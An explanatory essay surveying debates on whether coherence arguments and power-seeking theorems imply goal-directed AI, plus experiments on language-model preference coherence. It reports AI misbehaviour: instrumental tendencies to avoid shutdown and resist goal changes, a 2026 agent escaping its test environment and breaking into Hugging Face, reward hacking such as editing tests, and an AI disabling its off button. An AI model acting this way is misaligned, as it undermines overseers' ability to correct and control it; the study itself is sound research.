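The physical world could keep a record of the agent's actions even if no programmer adds a log. Turner notes that the effect disappears if the agent sees everything and the exact state of the world preserves a trace of every past action, as in Byrnes's example of the air molecules. The effect can survive if the agent sees only part of the world.

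Instead of giving an AI arbitrary preferences over logs, people may well ask it to cure a disease or win a game, and most such goals don't depend on which buttons it pressed. But this is a prediction about what designers will do, and it doesn't follow from coherence.

### When being off ends the record

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) asks what a superintelligent agent would choose if its desires were random, and begins by deciding what those desires can be about. Descriptions of outcomes leave out the agent's actions in a "small world" decision and include them in a "grand world" decision. Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike taking time off to disempower humanity, and small-world descriptions would exclude that possibility from the start.

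In a one-time grand-world decision, any available act is best for infinitely many sets of desires. If the desires are random, the agent is equally likely to prefer act A to act B or B to A. So far this agrees with Turner's result for action-observation histories.

But a preference for keeping options open returns when an agent makes several choices in a row. In Gallow's game "Take or Wait?", the agent sees a new prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are ten prizes, and an agent that waits nine times gets the last one. Even if we record every choice, there are only ten possible histories, and nine of them begin with waiting. If we rank the histories at random, the top one therefore begins with waiting 90 percent of the time.

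Turner's example differs because his dead agent keeps making choices, and the history keeps recording them. If "off" ended the screen experiment immediately, because a computer that is off can't press buttons, there would be one action-observation history after "off" and three after "on". A random ranking would again favor "on" three times in four. So Turner's "nonexistent" depends both on whether we record actions and on what we record after a shutdown.

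Gallow finds two other tendencies that remain in grand worlds. One is to keep current desires. Suppose an agent can either choose freely between prizes a and b or let someone change its desires so that it will pick a. It compares "changed, with a" to the better of "unchanged, with a" and "unchanged, with b". If the three values are independent random draws, the changed option is best only a third of the time.

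The other tendency is to leave less to chance. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two versions of each picture appears after "on". If we draw the value of every history from the same bell curve, the agent chooses "on" about 70 percent of the time instead of 75, because an average of two random values is less likely to be very high than a single value. Turner's theorem doesn't cover this case, since no relabeling turns a guaranteed blank screen into a coin flip between two pictures.

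These tendencies do not amount to a general drive to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that the tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligent AI would by default cause a catastrophe.

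### Counting functions and forecasting goals

All these percentages give each shuffled version equal weight, but nobody has shown that an AI is equally likely to end up with each one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. If most reward functions have bad results, designers should choose carefully, but it doesn't follow that they will choose a bad one.

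Thorstad's later paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates this with someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If blackmail and murder are added as options, helping comes out best in only a quarter of the ways to shuffle the values among the four acts, but he is no more likely to commit a crime than before.

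Thorstad also proposes replacing an AI's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, or dreams, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions recommend entering it. In the screen example, ten different dreams after "off" would make a random ranking favor "off" ten times in 13. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then adding Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would value the dreams about equally because they are much alike. Thorstad sympathizes with that answer, but it means giving up the method of counting states.

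The same answer works against Turner's result for action-observation histories. If an agent doesn't care which useless button it presses in front of a blank screen, the three histories after "off" have the same value, and shuffling the values should move them as a group. A random ranking then favors "on" three times in four again. Shuffling all six values separately assumes that the agent might care about useless buttons as much as about anything else. Critics similarly object that Gallow assumes how much an agent likes one world is no guide to how much it likes a similar one.

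Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from seizing control. An agent that wants to save the whales needs to keep running, but the theorem doesn't show that it would disempower humanity to avoid shutdown.

We could instead give more weight to simpler utility functions. Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, first thought the main result would survive this weighting, because a swapped function is only slightly more complicated than the original. Another commenter pointed out that a description of the swapped function has to specify which swap was made. Choosing among 10^196 swaps takes about 650 bits. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, all the swapped versions together might be no more likely than the original. Shah withdrew the argument, though he still expected a weaker effect in practice. For action-observation histories, Turner expects no preference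 to appear under this weighting either, because "1 for taking this action at this step, otherwise 0" is about equally simple for every action.

Christian Tarsney, the philosopher who wrote *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts equal weights as a way to represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, and asks what we can predict from that. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. But many pairs of positions don't compare so neatly. Take four outcomes and two positions:

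- In one position, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, and the other three become equally likely.
- In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

An agent that likes every outcome but one, with utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, gets an expected utility of 1 in the eliminating position and 5/6 in the boosting one. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 in the eliminating position and 1/2 in the boosting one. Shuffling utilities among the outcomes never turns one of these agents into the other, so we can't use it to predict which position a random agent will choose. We would have to know how picky the agent is, which also determined how much Wentworth and Lorell's theorem ruled out.

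Tarsney mostly leaves an agent's preferences about its own actions for later work, but suggests that they needn't remove the tendency toward power. If we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. In the screen example, if we gave each picture a random value and then added a separate random bonus or penalty for choosing "on", the agent would still choose "on" more than half the time. Turner's agents choose "on" exactly half the time because each complete history gets its own value, with no part of it coming from the picture alone.

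Turner himself later criticized applying these results to real systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his post on the three domains, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The post had treated a reward function as the agent's goal. Turner says that during training, reward usually just determines how to adjust the network after each attempt, and the trained system needn't pursue reward or act optimally. We therefore can't determine how often training produces each kind of goal by counting reward functions.

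He and Prasad Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimal behavior in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider agents that choose optimally, choose at random, or learn from their environment. Many of these are "retargetable", which means roughly that changing an agent's settings can make it aim at different outcomes. The paper shows that this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. These results count settings instead of utility functions, but Thorstad's objection still applies, because designers don't choose settings at random either.

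## Whether training pushes AI systems toward goals about outcomes

An AI system's goals depend on its training, which usually strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, and on which systems customers choose to pay for. These processes could favor an outcome-based objective, meaning a utility function that depends only on later states of the world and not on the actions that led there. If they do so strongly enough, we are unlikely to encounter agents that care about exact histories, even though such agents are possible in theory.

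### From conflicting preferences to consistent ones

Katja Grace made an early argument of this kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepts that any behavior maximizes some utility function, but doesn't think this makes coherence uninformative about behavior. Shah's argument is about which behavior coherence rules out, but a pressure toward coherence could make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out.

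She also points out that behavior can look coherent from outside while the preferences behind it conflict. Suppose an assistant program is buying you a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for less than you could have had for $5. An observer could explain this by saying the program likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually wants you to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

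Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

An AI's conflicts could get resolved in three ways. The AI might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more consistent competitors. Grace mostly discusses self-correction and expects the other two to work similarly.

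Grace then argues that removing conflicts between a system's preferences usually makes it more goal-directed. Suppose an AI sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. It might buy a red ball for fifteen blue balls and later sell it for ten, losing five. After a correction, it will probably value a red ball at a fixed number of blue balls, such as twelve. It will then waste fewer balls and so collect them more effectively. It could also become consistent by wanting only to ride a dolphin, but Grace considers that much less likely, because a corrected system should resemble the original. Similarly, two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving will get less far than either would alone.

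An AI that always values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days is consistent, so it has no internal reason to change, but its owner might have a reason to change it. If the owner would never pay $13 for a red ball and the AI pays $15 because it's Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money. Grace counts this as a similar pressure. It comes from the owner's preferences, though, and would apply just as much to a perfectly coherent AI that wanted the wrong things.

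Nobody knows how strong any of these pressures are. Grace notes that people still make the inconsistent choices Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years in which evolution could have corrected them. A follow-up page from AI Impacts lists what would have to be true for an AI to correct itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the inconsistency is spread across many preferences.
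- It stands to lose enough to make the problem worth fixing.
- It concludes that the loss is bad. It could instead reason that each trade was good, so losing the money must have been good too.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

An AI could also protect itself from money pumps without becoming coherent. One reader of Grace's essay suggested that an easy fix for one money pump might remove most of the reason to change anything else. Thornley's rule of never choosing something worse than an option already turned down is such a fix, and it leaves the agent's incomplete preferences unchanged.

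### What the pressure needs to start with

Shah replied that Grace had explained how a system with weak or conflicting goals might develop strong ones. He found that plausible, but his essay was about an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He doubted that expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, would care about anything however capable they became, and he had similar doubts about GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

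Grace and Shah ended up largely agreeing. Grace thought the pressure probably disappears in a system with no goals and has unknown strength in other systems, and Shah accepted that description. She also suggested the change from "imply" to "entail" in the title of Shah's essay, because in everyday English one thing can imply another without proving it.

The pressure toward coherence that Grace describes also doesn't by itself give a system goals about outcomes. If a system stays similar to what it was after its inconsistencies are corrected, then one that cares somewhat inconsistently about how it does things should come to care about that consistently. Removing conflicts between preferences doesn't change what they are about. Grace's argument depends heavily on her expectation that AI systems will begin with ordinary concerns such as money, points and clicks, which is a prediction about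 how people will build and train them.

Ngo instead objected that Grace's argument depends on preferences that exist inside an agent, separately from its behavior, and that nobody has said what those are. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thinks Shah's objection still applies to this suggestion because it again describes behavior.

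Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, answered that the concept could still be a great advance, for example if someone proved that doctors deciding whom to treat first should act as if each patient had a certain number of points, with similar injuries taking away similar numbers of points. Ngo agreed that this would help doctors set priorities, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. Health points leave out the cells, tissues and everything else that makes a liver work, and Ngo thinks utilities leave out just as much about how a mind works.

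This objection is more serious for some of Grace's examples than for others. We can ask the couple in the car what they want, and a programmer can sometimes find two conflicting rules in a program's code. But a large neural network stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, and we may not know what to look for in them.

### Grading by results

In 2026 Yudkowsky defended the coherence argument in a comment on Shah's essay. He presented a money pump like the one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, then argued that almost any training process that grades later results will give low scores to strategies that go in circles, and that evolution does something similar to animals. An AI could in principle overwhelmingly prefer a history in which it made circular trades, but Yudkowsky argued that training would eliminate such a preference.

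His example is from July 2026. An agent running on OpenAI models pursued a cybersecurity test so aggressively that it escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The incident fits Yudkowsky's account, but by itself it doesn't show how much of the behavior came from training on results and how much from the task the agent was given.

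Byrnes answered that the argument rests on two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave in certain dangerous ways, such as gathering resources. Coherence arguments can help support the second claim, but they don't establish the first. For example, a very capable agent that wanted only to act at random would have no reason to gather resources.

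Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky's comment offers a good reason to believe that AI systems will care about outcomes. Companies already use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's result, for example by running the code it wrote, and rewards the model if the code works. By default, Byrnes very strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and he thinks the possibility that they will also care substantially about other things is important for making AI safe.

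Part of the exchange was about what "coherence arguments" means. Another participant argued that people use the term for a wide range of claims, including claims about training, and that Shah's title is therefore false. Byrnes replied that it has always meant the step from caring about outcomes to acting consistently, and called the claim that companies will keep training on long tasks a forecast. Whatever we call them, the two claims need different evidence. We can verify the first by checking a proof, but we would have to revisit the forecast if companies changed their training methods.

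Byrnes described a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market to show how much depends on what people care about. The students don't care how much pretend money they finish with and would rather push share prices to their favorite funny numbers, so the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The other participant answered that these students will soon run out of money, and that anyone who trades consistently will then dominate the market. This is a good point about markets, but it holds only if at least one player wants the money or trades as if they did.

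### What a grade can and can't remove

Yudkowsky's claim is easiest to judge in a simplified model of training. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a habit by e^(−c), where c is the number of points by which the habit lowers the score. If going in a circle lowers the score by 0.01 points, 1,000 rounds multiply its odds by e^(−10), which turns even odds into odds of about 1 to 22,000. So even a small penalty can nearly eliminate a habit if training goes on long enough.

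Grading an AI by results removes its preferences about histories when they get in the way of those results, but has no tendency to remove the others. Suppose an AI avoids reading private files, which is a preference about its own actions. If no training task gives a higher score for reading them, this kind of training has no tendency to remove the reluctance. If the tasks do reward reading them, the reluctance will disappear.

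An AI that wants a result may act the same way in every training task as one that has learned to take the steps that usually lead to it. If so, both get the same scores, and the scores can't be used to tell them apart. They may behave differently later, in a situation where those steps no longer lead to that result.

Whether training pushes a system toward goals about outcomes also depends on what the grade measures. A program trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This worked well by the measure its designers had chosen, and because the program so rarely reached the finish, training had little chance to reinforce finishing. Yudkowsky specified training that grades later outcomes, and Wentworth and Lorell likewise had to exclude rewards before the end to prove their theorem.

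Other critics doubt that training reliably produces whatever earns the most reward. Training can only strengthen behavior that the system sometimes shows. For example, a strong chess program that is rewarded only for marching its king, unprotected, toward the enemy pawns may never earn the reward, because it already tends to avoid such positions. If the march takes ten moves and the program would make each of them 5 percent of the time, it will complete the march in about one game in ten trillion.

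Chess programs raise another difficulty, because an outcome might be only the result of a game. Programs trained to win have played far better than any human for years. A reader of Shah's essay observed that they don't shut down other programs on the same computer to get more processing power, though this might help them win. Another reader described how a chess program could learn to do this. If its search used up all the computer's memory, the operating system might close other programs to free some. The chess program could then search further and win more often, so training would strengthen the kind of search that caused this, even if the chess program had no information about other programs.

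This is a possible mechanism that no one had observed. A grade for winning can reward effects outside the game, but only if they happen during training and improve the score.

### Limits on size

Another reason to expect goals is Krueger's point that most policies are too large to build, so real systems have to be simpler. Krueger thinks this restores much of the argument Shah attacked, and is inclined to say that, given physical limits, any really general intelligence we can build must be goal-directed.

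Krueger borrows an analogy from Yudkowsky about an agent that understands all of mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would be hard to build because the mistake conflicts with everything else it knows. Krueger suspects that an agent with scattered and inconsistent aims would be hard to build for a similar reason. Shah didn't find the analogy convincing. It gives a reason to expect an AI's beliefs to fit together, but an agent can have consistent beliefs without having a goal.

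Limits on size favor planning, so we should expect compact and capable systems to plan, and planning requires a goal. In a building with 1,000 rooms, for example, a table with the right next step for every pair of starting room and destination needs 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries. A map with, say, 1,500 doors and a short search procedure can give the same directions.

But a planning system's goal can come from someone else. Shah pointed out to Kosoy that Google Maps finds routes to a given destination but doesn't try to acquire resources or stay switched on. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works entirely within a map that people gave it, while a generally intelligent agent has to build its own model of the world from very little, and any good enough model will include the fact that resources and survival are useful. Kosoy also thinks it makes little difference if a human carries out the plan,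 since a person who follows a plan without understanding it is just an extension of the AI.

Kosoy's reply shows why a general planner is more dangerous than a route finder, but not that the planner's goals must be about final states. Rules about histories can be short too. "Keep the lamp lit all day" and "never press the switch twice in a row" are both easy to state, and neither is about how the world ends up. Limits on the size of a utility function exclude one that lists a million histories one by one, but they allow short rules like these.

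### What people will pay for

When Shah wrote his essay, he didn't think that simply scaling up reinforcement learning with large neural networks would lead to general AI. He later came to think this was more likely, which also made him think powerful systems were more likely to have goals, though he wasn't sure that such training always produces them.

Wilken argues on an online forum that an employee who can work steadily toward a distant goal is worth more than one who can't, and that the same should be true of AI agents. Wilken also regards the skills needed for short tasks as a subset of those needed for long ones.

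AI may be able to provide much of its value without pursuing long-term goals. One forum contributor imagines improving an AI at every kind of problem except breaking a new, unsolved problem into ones it can already solve. Such an AI could outperform most people at most tasks and still do very badly at long projects. Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that AI systems might only state plans, without carrying them out, or might aim at properties of the plan itself, such as deference to a human user. Yudkowsky doubted that narrower systems would be enough, saying that long lists of shallow rules probably can't do AI safety research better than people can. Even if he is right, a company that sells customer service might not need that much ability.

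Employers pay for results, but they don't want a sales manager who meets every target by bribing customers. They value long-term employees partly because they trust them to follow the rules when nobody is watching. Wilken similarly objects to the idea that long-term coherence must conflict with being controllable. Customer demand is therefore a good reason to expect AI systems that pursue results, but it is also a reason to expect companies to train them on how they get those results.

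Competition could produce goal-directed systems even if no customer wanted them. One comment on *Agency and Coherence* compares agents to fire, because an agent uses money, knowledge and energy to get more of each, much as a fire uses heat to produce more heat. If AI systems compete for these resources, the ones that are good at gathering them will end up with most of them. But this selects for gathering resources, whatever the reason. An agent that enjoyed trading for its own sake, and was good at it, could do as well as one that wanted to be rich.

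Byrnes lists several similar arguments, including a race between companies to cut corners and the chance that a single careless developer will build something dangerous. He notes that each has counterarguments. None of the arguments depends on the expected-utility axioms.

### Claims about how an AI thinks

Some defenders of Yudkowsky think the dispute about behavior misses his point. One of them, in a discussion with Byrnes, says Yudkowsky's claim is that smart AI systems will think by comparing possible futures and choosing the best, even if their values are messy at first and change as they develop. This commenter grants that coherence arguments show only that an agent acts as if it had a utility function, and says nobody has explained well how to get from there to a claim about how the agent thinks.

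This version no longer requires the utility function to be about final states. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky has always allowed for preferences about the whole course of the world, but simplicity limits them, because the function has to exist somewhere in the AI's machinery and simpler functions are easier to learn. The commenter therefore says that people who hope for an AI that cares about how it acts should write down its utility function, because it may be far more complicated than they imagine. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't written one down and might get stuck if he tried.

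The commenter also warned against switching between two utility functions. Suppose an AI uses one function normally and another after someone presses a button. Under the first function, the future is worth 10 if the button never works and 4 if it does, so an AI using that function would see a gain of 6 from disabling the button. Byrnes replied that we can always combine such preferences into one utility function. A function over histories could assign the highest value to acting one way before the button is pressed and another way afterward, so disabling the button would gain nothing. This removes the conflict in theory, but training would still have to produce that function rather than the simpler pair.

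Another commenter in the same discussion thinks preferences about one's own actions are fragile for a different reason, which is that an AI may not pass them on to a successor it builds. An AI that doesn't want to commit murder itself, but has no further objection to murder, has no particular reason to give its successor the same scruple, just as people who dislike picking up insects are happy to let somebody else do it. An AI that wants more people to be alive does have a reason to build a successor that wants this too.

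Byrnes answered that some preferences about histories don't have this weakness. An AI that wants you to have power in the end might lock you up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand it over later. An AI that wants you to keep power the whole time can't do that. Its goal covers every moment but doesn't depend on who acts, so it has the same reason as the first AI to pass the goal on to a successor.

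The commenter agreed that such goals would last, but would still call them goals about consequences. So part of the disagreement is about what "outcome" means. If it covers everything that happens in the world over time, then the two agree that AI systems will probably care mostly about outcomes. If it means only how the world ends up, Byrnes's example isn't about an outcome. Wentworth and Lorell's proof that coherence restricts behavior uses this narrower meaning.

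### Comparing models before and after training

Experiments could settle some of this. Tak and colleagues found that models which reason before answering obey the axioms more often. This hints that training matters, because companies commonly train such models on results that a program can check, but the reasoning itself could explain the difference. A model could also give consistent answers about sums of money without caring only about results.

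A better test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same length of time, rewarding one for completing the tasks and the other for how well it did each step. Researchers would then give both copies new tasks in which the quickest way to succeed, such as editing the tests that check a program, breaks an instruction. Comparing two models already on the market would be much less informative, because they usually also differ in size, data and safety training.

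If one copy broke instructions 20 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, researchers would need many tasks and about 290 independent runs of each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would also have to check that both copies had identified the shortcut. Otherwise the copy that took it more often might just be better at finding it.

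Yudkowsky's argument would gain support if the copy trained on results broke more instructions than the other copy, if the gap grew with further training, and if it appeared in tasks unlike those used in training. Everyone should expect training to remove circles that lower the score, so habits that don't affect the score are a better test. Researchers could teach both copies a harmless habit, such as always asking before deleting a file, and make sure that it never affected the score. If training on results removed the habit anyway, it would be removing more than wasteful behavior. If the habit survived, and the model still asked first in new tasks where asking meant failing, that would favor Byrnes's view that an AI can be very good at getting results and still care about how it gets them.

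## How to test for goals without every system passing

A test for goals is useful only if some systems can fail it, so maximizing some utility function can't be the test if every system does that. Shah has agreed that tests some systems would fail are possible. A critic told him that the construction over histories works less well once we know an agent's counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would do in situations that never come up. Shah conceded that expected-utility maximization isn't an empty description of an agent whose counterfactual behavior we know.

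The critic's example was a bacterium swimming in search of food. If we assume it must use limited resources efficiently, the theorems predict something about how it swims, and that prediction could be wrong. Shah accepted that it is often obvious what counts as a resource for a particular system, but he saw this as a different kind of argument. His essay was about people who know only that a future system will be intelligent and who cannot yet examine any of its choices.

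Shah's construction starts from a complete policy, which already includes all counterfactual behavior, so knowing that behavior isn't enough to give us a test that an agent could fail. We also have to decide which outcomes in different situations count as the same.

### Running the same model again

AI models make such tests practical because we can restart a model from a saved state and ask it each question with the same past. Suppose we offer one copy of a language model a parrot or a piano, a second copy a piano or a bicycle, and a third a bicycle or a parrot. If they choose the parrot, the piano and the bicycle, respectively, no ranking of the three gifts fits their answers, as long as we count each gift as the same outcome in both questions that offer it.

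Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may give different answers to the same question. Experimenters therefore ask each question many times and record how often the model chooses each option. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that this variation isn't irrational in itself, but that researchers need a standard for how lopsided the answers must be before they count as a preference.

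### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when this helps us predict it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* applies the idea to the twitching robot by comparing two computer programs. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and calculates which action maximizes a utility function that favors those exact twitches. The second program is longer but predicts nothing more, so the robot fails the test.

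Shah objected that many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet nobody should worry about a laptop taking over the world. Comparing program lengths makes the test depend less on the observer, but the lengths depend on the programming language. Changing the language can shift the comparison by at most a fixed amount, which may still be enough to change the result when the lengths are close.

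Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that says how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by a utility function that it tries to maximize. They start with even odds between the two and update on the system's behavior with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed actions, averaged over all the goals under consideration. D is the same average for the device descriptions. Both averages depend on prior weights, which measure how plausible each description was before anyone watched the system.

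Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, its rule must choose one of four moves in each of 24 situations, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons but sometimes takes a wrong step. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

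| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

An agent in this sense doesn't need to plan. Part of the Go program AlphaGo picks moves without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its millions of internal numbers. Dennett's borderline case is a thermostat, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

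The twitching robot counts as a device here because a one-line rule predicts its behavior perfectly, and the assumption that it wants a balloon does not. But this result depends on considering only balloons as goals. If we add twitching as a goal, the agent description can predict the robot just as well, and the prior weights then determine the classification.

A common prior halves a description's weight for every extra bit of length. If the rule "always twitch" and a utility function that rewards twitching both take 20 bits, the odds between a device and an agent are even. Orseau and colleagues noticed a similar problem with a prior that also penalizes slow computation. Their method penalizes devices for every calculation but doesn't penalize agents for planning, so everything might look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of a utility function twice, which in the twitching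 example would make the odds about a million to one in favor of a device.

The list of goals can matter even more. In one run, the triangle seems to head for one balloon and then turns toward another. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the odds favor the device description by about a trillion to one, but if agents may occasionally switch goals, the same path favors the agent description by about 700 trillion to one.

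### Naming the variables

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask the experimenter to name one or more variables that the goal might be about, such as whether a mouse gets some cheese. Their score then measures how much better we can predict the mouse's behavior by assuming that it maximizes a utility function over those variables than by guessing at random.

Real agents make mistakes, so the prediction allows for different levels of competence. For a single decision, it makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β is the level of competence. When β is 0, the agent acts at random, and when β is very large, it almost always takes the best action. With n possible actions, the score is

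the highest value, over all β, of the average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n).

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The score is then

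0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum with two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Avoidance that consistent is unlikely to be an accident.

If we don't know the utility function, we can try every function over the named variables and keep the highest score. Suppose the lamp robot acts once, by pressing the switch, waiting or twitching, and the lamp is equally likely to start lit or dark. One version of the robot always twitches, and another presses the switch if the lamp is dark and waits if it is lit. With three actions, the maximum score is ln 3, or about 1.10.

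| Variables we name | Robot that always twitches | Robot that keeps the lamp lit |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp at the start, and the robot's action | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| The lamp at the start and at the end | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| The lamp at the end | 0 | 0.75 |

If we include the robot's action, both robots get the maximum, which is Shah's result again. If we include the lamp's state before and after, a preference for leaving it unchanged explains why the twitching robot never presses the switch, but not why it twitches instead of waiting. If we include only the lamp's final state, no preference between lit and dark helps predict the twitching robot, because it leaves a lit lamp lit and a dark lamp dark. The robot that keeps the lamp lit doesn't reach 1.10 in the lower rows because preferences about the lamp can't explain why it waits instead of twitching.

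MacDermott and colleagues say that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score on its own actions, and that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore not be very insightful. An experimenter can also leave out the variable the system's behavior is directed toward, so a low score may mean only that the experimenter tested the wrong variables.

Their scores also depend on how hard the goal is to achieve. They enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The policy's score for the actual goal fell, because more policies would succeed by luck. But the score stayed high when they tried many utility functions, because the agent had gone to the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted those in particular.

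### Do language models rank outcomes consistently?

Researchers who test language models usually describe the outcomes in words. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the option listed first counts as indifferent.

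They then fitted a bell curve to each outcome, with its average utility μ and variance σ². The predicted chance that a model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If x is better by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so if 1,000 fitted numbers predict the choices well, the utilities really do summarize the model's behavior.

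Larger models' choices were easier to predict. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 percent for a model choosing at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. These tests measure coherence over short descriptions of the world and count the same words as the same outcome in every question, so models could fail them, and smaller ones often did.

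Other studies have found less consistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If answers come from one ranking plus random noise, and A beats B 70 percent of the time while B beats C 80 percent of the time, then A should beat C at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task.

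Earlier research had shown that rewording a question or reordering the options can change a model's answer. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the wording and order held fixed, and the inconsistencies remained. For example, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

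One suggested explanation for circular answers is that a model may hold several consistent rankings and switch between them. Suppose it is equally likely to use A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. This is the voting paradox, in which voters with consistent preferences produce a circular result. On the moral dilemmas, about five rankings fitted one model's answers best, while a single ranking was enough for another model. If this explanation is right, whether a model is coherent depends on whether we count it as one agent or several. Circular answers about city populations probably just reflect patchy knowledge, since those questions have correct answers.

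Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. They took 100 outcome descriptions from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. They asked models to choose between each of the seven versions and the same 30 other outcomes, repeating each pair 20 times. A model that prefers an outcome to an alternative should prefer an improved version at least as strongly, so it should never choose the outcome less often as the outcome improves.

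On average, 59.5 percent of these seven-step sequences never fell, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 percent across 16 model configurations. Yet models asked to compare two versions directly picked the better one 97 percent of the time, so they mostly understood which was better. Reasoning before answering raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3 to 58.2 percent, but larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

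This test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. Seven different rates in random order would pass one time in 5,040. But a model can pass without responding to the improvements, since a flat sequence never falls. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, had unusually flat sequences, and fewer of them showed a clear upward trend than for any other configuration. It may have scored high partly because it did not respond to the improvements.

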